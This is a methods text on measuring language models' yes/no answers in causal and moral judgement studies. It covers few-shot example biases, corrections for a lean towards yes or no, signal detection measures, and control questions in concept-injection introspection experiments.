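The average can hide how much the forms disagree. It is 0.6 if a model endorses an act with probability 0.6 under both wordings, but also if the model endorses it with probability 1.0 under one wording and 0.2 under the other. In the first case the model has a mild preference, while in the second its answer changes with the verb. Scherrer and colleagues therefore reported a measure of consistency across forms alongside the average. For a pair of reversed questions, reporting $b$ serves the same purpose.

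Averaging across question forms also cancels only the biases that those forms balance. Six wordings that all end in "yes or no" share the same position effect, so averaging them leaves it in place. When a bias is strong enough to push nearly every answer to "no", as with Sonnet 4.5, the average is close to 0.5 for every story, which leaves little difference between stories to recover. A researcher who finds this should change the format, for instance to ratings or free text, because adding more yes/no wordings won't restore those differences.

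## What examples in the prompt do to the answer

Researchers often show a model the format they want instead of describing it. They put a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, in front of the real one:

```
Is 8 plus 5 equal to 12? No
Is 9 minus 2 equal to 7? Yes
[story] Did Billy cause the horse to break?
```

The prompts in *RBCorr* (2026), a study of response bias, include two examples, one answered "No" and one answered "Yes". A prompt without examples is called zero-shot.

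Examples in the prompt help base models most. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked models about political attitudes and measured the normalised probability of "yes". Without examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens. With 60 answered survey questions in the prompt, most of the probability fell on those two words. Instruction-tuned models have less to gain because they already mostly follow the format. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples raised the share of valid answer labels only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant.

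But the two sums above show the model more than the answer format. Half of their answers are "yes", including the most recent one. Both sums are also clear-cut, which may affect how clear a case has to be before the model answers "yes". Any of these features can change the probability of "yes" for Billy, even though his story is the same.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that the examples in a prompt could greatly change GPT-3's accuracy. They gave a version with 2.7 billion parameters four film-review snippets labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new snippet to label. Changing only the order of the four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases.

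Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that occurs most often in the examples. On a test of factual recall with four solved examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. On a task with 14 topics, adding a single example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's label.

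Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour the answer in the last example, and it can do so even when most of the examples have a different one. When three Positive examples were followed by one Negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews Negative. On the factual test, it overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the fourth's by 16.1.

Common token bias comes from pretraining, so it occurs even when the prompt contains no examples. The model chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of each. Across the 14 topics, how often the model chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how often the topic's name appears on the web. "Yes" and "no" can also differ in how common they are, and so in how often a model chooses them. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models without examples and conclude from the models' strong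 leans toward one answer that this kind of bias has not "aged out".

The three biases together typically produced a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, but its accuracy rose to 94% when a review was classed as positive only if that probability exceeded 0.68 instead of 0.50. The model could therefore distinguish positive from negative reviews, but the prompt had shifted the cut-off needed to separate them.

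Such a shift can hide an experimental effect. If examples with mostly "yes" answers push the probability of "yes" towards 1 for both versions of Billy's story, forbidding Billy to climb on will make little difference to that probability, even if its effect in log-odds is unchanged.

### Reordered examples and wrong answers

Balancing the labels of the examples doesn't remove the effect of their order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four example film reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly all the reviews it classified the same label.

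No order of the examples was good in general. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. A researcher therefore can't rely on an order that worked in an earlier study. Adding more examples raised accuracy, but it still varied widely between orders.

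Whether the answers in the examples were correct mattered much less. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels of 16 examples with random ones, and the 12 models they tested typically lost 0 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in several models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout.

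This is consistent with the majority label bias, because Min and colleagues drew each random label with equal probability, which kept their examples roughly balanced. In their experiments, a wrong "yes" did little harm to accuracy, but that doesn't show how four "yes" answers in a row would affect a probability.

### What persists in newer models

Order effects on accuracy have become much smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5 Nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy was typically 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 across different sets. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more (2.3) than the choice of examples (2.0).

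Those figures may understate the problem for a study that reads probabilities. All the tasks had correct answers, and the classification tasks had at least four options, with the same number of examples of each. Accuracy also doesn't change if the top answer stays the same, even when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

Unbalanced labels can still have a large effect on a yes/no reading. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They compared the logits of "Yes" and "No" and took the higher one as the verdict. The answers under judgement stayed the same, and only the four solved examples changed. Here is how often the judge accepted an answer on two sets of 200:

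| Labels of the four examples | First set (humans accept 56.5%) | Second set (humans accept 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (other examples) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers in the first set and wrongly rejected 7. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the bias works in only one direction because the judge already leans slightly towards "Yes". They argue that "Yes" examples increase this lean, while "No" examples must first cancel it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't record the size of the logit differences, which would have tested it.

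The evidence for a one-way bias is also weak. Only one group of examples had three "Yes" labels and only one had three "No" labels, and the "Yes" group contained a different mix of questions. The examples in each group were always in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of "Yes" labels from the effect of the last label. It does show that a lopsided set of four examples can raise "Yes" by 20 to 30 points in a model from 2024.

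How much examples help now depends heavily on the model. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's classification scores by 1% to 3%, and Qwen3-8B's often by more than 10%. GPT-5.2 gained almost 4% on two tasks that were more subjective, one of them about sarcasm. The study describes examples as a "strong external prior", especially for small models and subjective tasks. Questions about blame and permissibility are subjective, so a strong model's small gains on factual tasks are weak evidence that examples will have little effect on its answers there.

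### When stability is misleading

The survey experiment by Haller and colleagues separates the form of the examples from their content. The 60 answers came from one of 192 elected Swiss politicians, and the model had to predict how that person would answer a further question. The researchers also ran a version with random answers to the 60 questions. They then reworded each target question in 50 ways and measured how much the model's bias varied, where bias is its average yes-probability minus the share of politicians who agreed:

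| Instruction-tuned model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |

The figures are in percentage points. Random answers made all three models more stable, although they contained no information about anyone's opinions. They also led to different results from the real answers, and for some models and questions the bias changed sign. So if adding examples reduces the spread across wordings, the reading has become more reliable, but this is little evidence that it is valid.

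The base version of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter open model, is an extreme case. After all 60 examples, it answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, but with fewer examples it did not always answer "no". In shuffled and shortened versions of the questionnaire, the last example also strongly influenced the models' answers, so the recency bias found in GPT-3 also occurs in later models.

The larger models clearly used the content of the real answers. Llama 3.1 405B predicted 88.8% of the politicians' answers correctly, whereas always guessing the more popular answer would have scored 61.6%. None of the 60 questions was the target question, but examples can still reveal an answer they don't contain, because a person's views on taxes and nuclear power help predict their views on the free market.

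### What an example can give away

In an experiment on causal judgement, an example can come from an unrelated task, from the same task, or from the judgement under study. Sums, an unrelated task, show that the answer is one word but reveal nothing about causes. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of human-like reasoning errors in models, used examples from other tasks to show the format without pushing the model either way. With one OpenAI model, these examples produced no clear trend in two of the biases under study. The drawback, as Min and colleagues found, is that unrelated text can help less than text of the right kind.

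An example from the same task shows what the question means:

```
A ball hit a vase and the vase fell. Did the ball cause the vase to fall? Yes
A clock chimed as a vase fell. Did the clock cause the vase to fall? No
```

Such examples can help a weak model considerably. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models infer from general statements that have exceptions. Examples raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku by 25 points but lowered that of the stronger Claude 3 Opus by 7. The answers given in the examples need to be ones that nearly everybody accepts, but even those can affect what the model counts as a "yes". The ball is the only cause in its story, whereas Billy is a partial cause alongside Suzy's weight, so a model might conclude from the ball example that a partial cause doesn't deserve a "yes".

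The third kind of example hands over the result:

> A shelf can hold one box, and Ann's is already there. Ben has been told to keep off the shelf but adds his box. The shelf collapses. Did Ben cause the collapse? Yes

Nie and colleagues include the merry-go-round story because people often pick out an event that breaks a norm as the cause. After reading about Ben, a model could give "yes" a high probability for Billy because it also picks out the norm-breaking event, because it is repeating the last answer, or because it is matching Billy to Ben, who also broke a rule and broke something.

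Balancing the labels makes this worse. If the researcher adds "Did Ann cause the collapse? No", the prompt has one "yes" and one "no", which removes the majority label bias. But the two examples together demonstrate the norm effect, because they label the person who broke the rule a cause and the person who kept it not a cause. If the model's answer about Billy changes with whether he was allowed to act, it could be copying the pattern from Ben and Ann.

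The same can happen with other features of a story. Nie and colleagues studied six features in their causal stories, including whether the person knew what they were doing and whether they acted or failed to act. A researcher testing one of these should keep it constant across the examples or leave it out.

### Is it fair to test a model without examples?

Lampinen (2024) argues in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that zero-shot tests can be unfair to models. The paper's example is a comparison of humans and models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, where the reader has to track which verb is singular and which is plural. The humans had done 40 practice trials and received feedback after every trial, while the models had received no instructions, practice or feedback.

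Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the same sentences. Without a prompt, it did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. When two correct sentences came first, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable", it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. Lampinen also reexamined the human data, and people seemed to do no better than chance the first time they saw the hardest type of sentence after practice.

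Internet training data includes jokes, careless forum posts and deliberately bad grammar, and without context a model may continue in any of those styles. Lampinen compares a zero-shot test to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. In a further test, a prompt of eight sentences without nesting still brought Chinchilla's error rate well below the human rate in the hardest condition. The prompt seems to have worked mainly by showing that the sentences should be correct.

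Aher and colleagues require zero-shot prompts when a model simulates a human experiment. Neither the prompt nor the model's training data should contain earlier data from that experiment, because the model may repeat those data. They concede that this is hard to enforce for models that other people have trained. If the training text included papers about the merry-go-round story, the story isn't new to the model even when the prompt contains no examples, which is a reason to write new stories.

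Clear instructions and a few unrelated examples, such as sums, satisfy both positions. Lampinen wants models to have the context that people had, but also advises against prompts that give away the answers. Aher and colleagues object to prompts that contain data from the experiment itself.

If the human participants practised on the judgement under study, giving the model matching examples is fair to it, but the result shows what people and models do after training on that judgement. If the participants simply read a story and answered, showing the model four solved causal stories would give it help that they never had. The choice also depends on what the study claims. Examples help to reveal an ability, such as handling nested clauses. When a study measures what the model does unprompted, such as whether it blames rule-breakers, examples can create the behaviour.

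### A design that measures the effect of examples

Since no single set of examples is neutral, the safest approach is to vary the examples and measure how the answer changes. A workable design is to ask about each story with no examples, with two and with four. Each set of examples should have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and cover unrelated content, such as sums.

Two examples have two orders. Four examples, two of each answer, have six label orders (4!/(2!·2!)) and 24 full orders, because each label order allows two arrangements of the "yes" examples and two of the "no" examples. With the zero-shot prompt, that makes 27 prompts per story. Using each with the original and reversed questions, and with both answer orders, makes 108 prompts per story, or 15,552 readings for 144 stories. If that is too many, using one full order for each of the six label orders reduces the 27 prompts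 to nine. Those six orders should put each example last at least once.

Here are invented results for the six label orders, with Y for "yes" and N for "no":

| Label order | P(yes), Billy forbidden | P(yes), Billy allowed | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N N Y Y | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| N Y N Y | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Y N N Y | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| N Y Y N | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| Y N Y N | 0.52 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
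| Y Y N N | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

The yes-probability for the forbidden Billy ranges from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the order of the examples, so we can't tell from the study whether the model judges Billy to be the cause. The effect of the rule is more stable, at about 1 in log-odds in every row. The average log-odds for the forbidden Billy are 1.37 when the last example's answer is "yes" and 0.03 when it is "no", a difference of 1.34, so the last answer has a larger effect here than the rule.

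Both versions of a story must get the same examples in the same order. If the forbidden version of Billy's story got the order in the first row and the allowed version got the order in the last row, the effect would appear to be 3.0 instead of 1.0. Software that reshuffles the examples for every question adds such differences to the data as noise.

Trying every order of one set of examples also doesn't show how results would vary with other sets, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters at least as much as their order in most models. Ahmad and colleagues recommend drawing examples at least four different times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Coverage should also be reported for each number of examples, because a base model may have almost none without examples and nearly full coverage with four.

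If the rule has about the same effect when the prompt has no examples as when it has solved sums, the examples probably didn't create the effect. If the effect appears only after solved causal stories, the researcher can swap the answers in those stories, so that Ann caused the collapse and Ben didn't. If the model then gives a higher probability of "yes, Billy caused it" when Billy was permitted to act than when he was forbidden, it is copying the examples.

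## Correcting for a lean towards yes or no

Balanced examples and reversed questions reduce the effect of a model's lean towards yes or no, but some usually remains. A researcher who has token probabilities can try to remove the rest arithmetically. Whether this is worth doing depends on the claim, because a constant lean invalidates some results but doesn't affect others.

### Why differences survive in log-odds

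Suppose the log-odds of "yes" for story $i$ are

$$L_i = s_i + b$$

where $s_i$ depends on the story and $b$ is the lean, which is the same for every story. As on Huang's curve, the lean cancels when the researcher subtracts one story's log-odds from another's, but not when the researcher subtracts probabilities. Take a model that would be undecided about Billy if he were allowed on the horse, and for which forbidding him adds 1 to the log-odds:

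| Lean | P(yes), Billy allowed | P(yes), Billy forbidden | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 |

Suppose the first and last rows come from two different models. The rule has the same effect on the log-odds of both, and only their leans differ, but a study that reports probabilities will find a large effect on one model and hardly any on the other. This is a false interaction, because the rule's effect only seems to depend on the model. The same thing can happen within one model if "Did Billy cause it?" and "Is Billy to blame?" produce different leans. Probabilities can even reverse the comparison. If the rule added 1.5 to the log-odds of the model with the lean of −4, its probability of "yes" would rise by only 0.06, and it would still look less sensitive than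 the other model even though it is more sensitive.

The researcher has to convert each reading to log-odds before averaging over stories. Averaging the probabilities first and converting afterwards brings the problem back.

All this assumes that the lean is constant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides a test. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions (the instruction-tuned or reasoning models made from them) judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were by an AI. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text.

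In the base models, the log-odds moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but by nearly the same amount for every text (the standard deviation between texts was 0.08 to 0.33). In five of the six post-trained models, they moved by 3.67 to 10.93, and much less evenly, with standard deviations of up to 3.14. So a constant lean is a good approximation for these base models and a rough one for most of the post-trained models. Two versions of one story differ by only a few words, so their leans may be closer than those of two unrelated texts, but Laubrock didn't test that.

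Log-odds also aren't on the same scale across models. Among texts of the same class, their standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 in Laubrock's base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. An effect of 1 would be large for the base models but unremarkable for some of the post-trained ones. Dividing each effect by that model's standard deviation makes the comparison fairer, though the standard deviation can also be small because the model barely distinguishes the items.

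### Estimating the lean from an empty prompt

Zhao and colleagues proposed the best-known correction in 2021, for GPT-3. They kept the instructions and solved examples but replaced the text to be judged with "N/A". They reasoned that a model without a lean should then give each answer the same probability. With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after the empty input and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, this amounts to subtracting the log-odds of the empty input:

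$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L - L_{\text{empty}}$$

For "N/A", the log-odds of "Positive" are ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48. A review with a 0.60 probability of "Positive" has log-odds of 0.41. The correction lowers this to −0.08, a probability of 0.48, so the review's label changes from positive to negative. With four solved examples, the correction raised the smallest GPT-3 model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%.

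How well the correction works depends on which empty input is used. In a test with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with the word "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, which gave 79.0%.

The meaning of "N/A" can also affect the answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. When both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Similarly, if a prompt asks whether Billy caused the horse to break but contains no story, "no" is a reasonable answer, since nothing in the text suggests that he did. Subtracting the log-odds of "yes" on that prompt from the log-odds on each real story would push every answer towards "yes".

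### Centring on the dataset

The alternative is to estimate the lean from the real questions. If half of the correct answers are "yes", the log-odds of a model without a lean should average about zero, so the researcher subtracts whatever the average turns out to be:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_i - \bar{L}$$

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, apply this correction to the two answers separately, using the term

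$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\log P(\text{yes})} - \overline{\log P(\text{no})}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{L}$$

To remove a lean towards "yes", $c$ has to come off the log-probability of "yes" and go onto that of "no":

$$(\log P(\text{yes}) - c) - (\log P(\text{no}) + c) = L_i - 2c = L_i - \bar{L}$$

The signs are reversed in the paper's description, which would double the lean. Suppose the average log-odds are 1.2, so $c$ is 0.6, and one question has log-probabilities of −0.6 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no". The correct signs change that question's log-odds from 0.6 to −0.6, whereas the reversed signs change them to 1.8. The lean nearly disappears in Bhatt and Ivanova's results, so they presumably used the correct signs in their calculation, but someone who programs the method from the text could get it wrong. Their follow-up, *RBCorr*, avoids the problem by subtracting each answer's average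 log-probability from its log-probability, which gives the same log-odds as the correct signs.

### How well the two corrections work

Bhatt and Ivanova tested eight open base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They used two sets of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" was the correct answer to half the questions in each. The first set had 2,100 general-knowledge questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The second had 2,056 questions that each followed a sentence of context. For example, one asked whether Chao is hindering Yan, after a sentence saying that Chao is making Yan's job easier. They gave the models each question either alone or after a one-line instruction and two solved examples, one answered "yes" and one "no".

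The study measures bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. All four models in a family leaned the same way on a given question set and prompt, but the direction could differ between question sets or prompts. Without examples, every family leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. Adding the instruction and examples reduced the lean in three families. In MPT, it turned a slight lean towards "yes" on the general-knowledge questions into a lean towards "no". The instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than the base models.

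Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that people's tendency to say "yes" is probably social. If it arose simply because "yes" is common in language, models trained on language should share it, but the models they tested don't do so consistently. This evidence is suggestive at best, because models learn from text that is very different from the speech a child hears, and about half of these models had further training on how to reply.

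The study then compared centring with an empty-prompt correction. These are the average changes relative to the uncorrected results, where −100% means that the bias has gone and anything beyond that means that it has reversed:

| Questions and prompt | Empty prompt: bias | Empty prompt: accuracy | Centring: bias | Centring: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no examples | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
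| With context, no examples | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| General knowledge, two examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| With context, two examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The empty-prompt correction overshot in three of the four cases, and in the last one it left a lean about as large as the original in the opposite direction. Centring removed nearly all of the bias every time, but centring on a balanced set should do this almost by construction, even though Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the centring term on 80% of the questions and applied it to the rest. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that centring removed an error.

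The comparison is also unfair to Zhao and colleagues' method. Bhatt and Ivanova's empty prompt was only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, so it measured how common "yes" and "no" are in general and did not capture any lean produced by the instruction, the examples or the question format. *RBCorr* tested Zhao and colleagues' method with two solved examples in the prompt. On the questions with context, this method and centring each raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by 6.6 percentage points. On a set of short reading-comprehension questions, where the model gave the same answer about 91% of the time, Zhao and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 11.8 points and centring raised it by 28.9.

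Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a much larger lean in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its log-odds for "yes" were usually higher for the valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The log-odds were all positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

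Villuri and colleagues estimated a correction of about 2.93 from arguments with a different logical structure from the ones they tested. Subtracting it from the log-odds raised accuracy to 81.0%. Subtracting the median log-odds, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. The empty-prompt correction reached only 55.9%, and its estimate of the lean varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Four solved examples had almost the same effect as the subtraction, moving the average log-odds to zero, mostly preserving the items' ranking, and giving an accuracy of 81.4%.

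Decision models can need a correction too. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) had these models judge each option with a yes/no question, then found the cut-off that best separated correct options from incorrect ones. The best cut-off was below 0.5 for six of nine combinations of model and dataset, and no higher than 0.13 on one dataset.

A correction estimated in one setting rarely works in another. *RBCorr* counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Correction terms taken from another model or another prompt succeeded in about 10% of cases, and terms from another dataset in 22%. About 100 questions were generally enough to estimate a new correction.

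Subtraction cannot correct scores that rank the answers in the wrong order. When Villuri and colleagues prompted a larger model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, one version of the prompt gave an AUC of 0.03, meaning the model nearly always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Its accuracy after the correction was still about 50%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists usually separate a lean from the ability to tell items apart with signal detection theory. It assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them (it has nothing to do with the $c$ in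 Bhatt and Ivanova's correction). The formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of "yes" answers when "no" is correct. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. A negative criterion is a lean towards "yes". Here are three invented models on a balanced test:

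| Model | $H$ | $F$ | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

All three have the same accuracy, but A and B distinguish the items better than C and would reach 74% without their leans. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair like A and B. On a test of when to use a software tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it on most items.

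Hasan and colleagues prefer to report the damage from a lean instead of correcting for it. Their "competence floor" is the lower of a model's accuracy on items where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on items where "no" is correct. The floor is 0.50 for A and B and 0.70 for C, so it ranks the models in the opposite order from $d'$. It is the better guide to how a model will perform without correction, while $d'$ is the better guide to how well the model can distinguish "yes" items from "no" items.

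If $H$ or $F$ is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of items, so 50 hits out of 50 count as 0.990. This keeps $z$ finite but can't recover lost information. For the small Qwen model that always said "yes", $H$ and $F$ are equal, so $d'$ is zero. With log-odds, the researcher can instead use $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$, as Laubrock does, which gives the same model a $d'$ of about 1.7.

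Laubrock also checked whether the theory fits language models. If it does, telling a model that a different share of the texts is AI-written should shift its criterion but not its sensitivity ($d'$). In the 14 comparisons where the answers were not nearly all the same, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and $d'$ in three, which is a reasonable fit.

Another weakness of the simple formulas is that they assume the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) studied the probabilities that three models gave to their own answers to factual questions, and found that the ratio of the two standard deviations was well below 1, typically between 0.52 and 0.84. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 and the averages differ by 1.5 times the smaller standard deviation. Moving the threshold from the lower average to one smaller standard deviation above it then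 raises the formula's $d'$ from 0.9 to 1.3, although only the lean has changed. Cacioli's task wasn't a yes/no task, so the ratio may be different there. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is safer when log-odds are available.

Signal detection can still be useful for stories without correct answers. The researcher can treat the forbidden versions as one kind of item and the allowed versions as the other. $d'$ then measures how well the model's answers separate the two kinds, whatever the right verdict on Billy may be. The criterion is less informative, because its zero is the midpoint between these particular stories. Dong and colleagues make the same objection to comparing criteria across ordinary benchmarks.

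They avoided this problem by building questions whose evidence follows from a rule. In one, a room is very dry and the model is asked whether using a humidifier is wise. The rule computes how much closer the humidifier brings the room to its normal state, and the correct answer is "yes" if the result is above zero. Of the 21 models whose thresholds they could estimate well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Reversing the wording of the questions showed that in four of 16 models this was mostly a preference for the word "no". There is no comparable rule for how much blame Billy deserves, so the lean can't be measured this way on that question.

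### Questions without an answer key

Centring has the same difficulty, because in $L_i = s_i + b$, adding 1 to every $s_i$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ leaves every reading unchanged. A model that readily judges people to be at fault and a model that leans towards the word "yes" can therefore produce identical data. Centring separates $s_i$ from $b$ by assuming that the $s_i$ average zero. On a factual test, this is plausible if the answer key is half "yes" and the "yes" items are about as clear-cut as the "no" items. (If the share of "yes" answers is known but isn't half, the researcher can choose the cut-off that produces that share.) On moral questions, centring makes an assumption about the judgements the researcher is trying to measure.

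Suppose a model has no lean towards yes or no, and it is asked whether the act of cruelty in each of four stories was wrong. Its log-odds of "yes" are 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, so "yes" is the more likely answer for all four. Centring subtracts the mean, 1.5, and leaves −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The model now appears to answer "no" for two of the acts, because centring has removed its general tendency to answer that cruelty is wrong.

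A researcher could shift the model's log-odds until its share of "yes" matches people's, but could then no longer test whether the model blames more readily than people do. Estimating the lean on factual questions and subtracting it from the log-odds on moral ones is also risky, because corrections in *RBCorr* rarely transferred from one dataset to another.

Centring can also erase an experimental effect. If the log-odds average 1.5 for the forbidden versions and 0.5 for the allowed ones, centring each group separately makes both averages zero. The same happens if a program centres the data in batches and each batch contains only one condition. Both conditions need the same correction, which cancels when the researcher subtracts one condition's log-odds from the other's. A study that reports only differences in log-odds therefore doesn't need to correct for a constant lean.

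| Claim | Does it hold if the lean is constant but unknown? |
|---|---|
| "Yes" is more probable for story 1 than for story 2 | Yes |
| Forbidding Billy adds 1 to the log-odds | Yes |
| Forbidding Billy adds 23 points to the probability | Only at this lean |
| The rule matters more to one model than to another | In log-odds, if the models' scales are comparable |
| The model judges that Billy caused the accident | No |
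| The model blames people more often than humans do | No |

The last two claims need evidence about where zero lies. Reversed questions can supply some of it if the two wordings are true opposites. The first two claims need the lean to be the same for both stories or both versions. A manipulation that itself makes "yes" more likely would break that condition.

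## Control questions: does "yes" rise for the wrong reason?

Subtracting log-odds removes a constant bias towards "yes", but not a bias that the edit to the story creates. Suppose that forbidding Billy to climb on adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" for every question about the story, including "Was the horse made of wood?" The log-odds for the causal question will also rise by 1, and the rise will look just like a judgement about causes. Measuring the model's bias before the edit can't detect this, because the added bias appears only after the edit.

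The best-documented case comes from experiments on whether language models can report changes to their own internal states. When researchers altered a model's internal processing and asked whether it had noticed, "yes" became much more likely. The same alteration also made "yes" more likely in reply to "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

### Injecting a concept

As a model processes text, each layer produces a new list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. In concept injection, the researcher finds a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a concept and adds it to the activations while the model is processing some other text:

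$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is the concept's vector and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) computed a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words. Injected at high strengths, such a vector makes the model talk about bread whatever the prompt.

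Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and claimed detection before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

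The absence of false alarms in trials without an injection rules out a constant lean towards "yes", but not one that the injection causes. To test for that, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model didn't answer "yes" any more often. Injecting random vectors, even much larger ones, led it to claim detection in only 9 of 100 trials. The model might also have been claiming detection just so that it could mention the injected word, so Lindsey tried another prompt that invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

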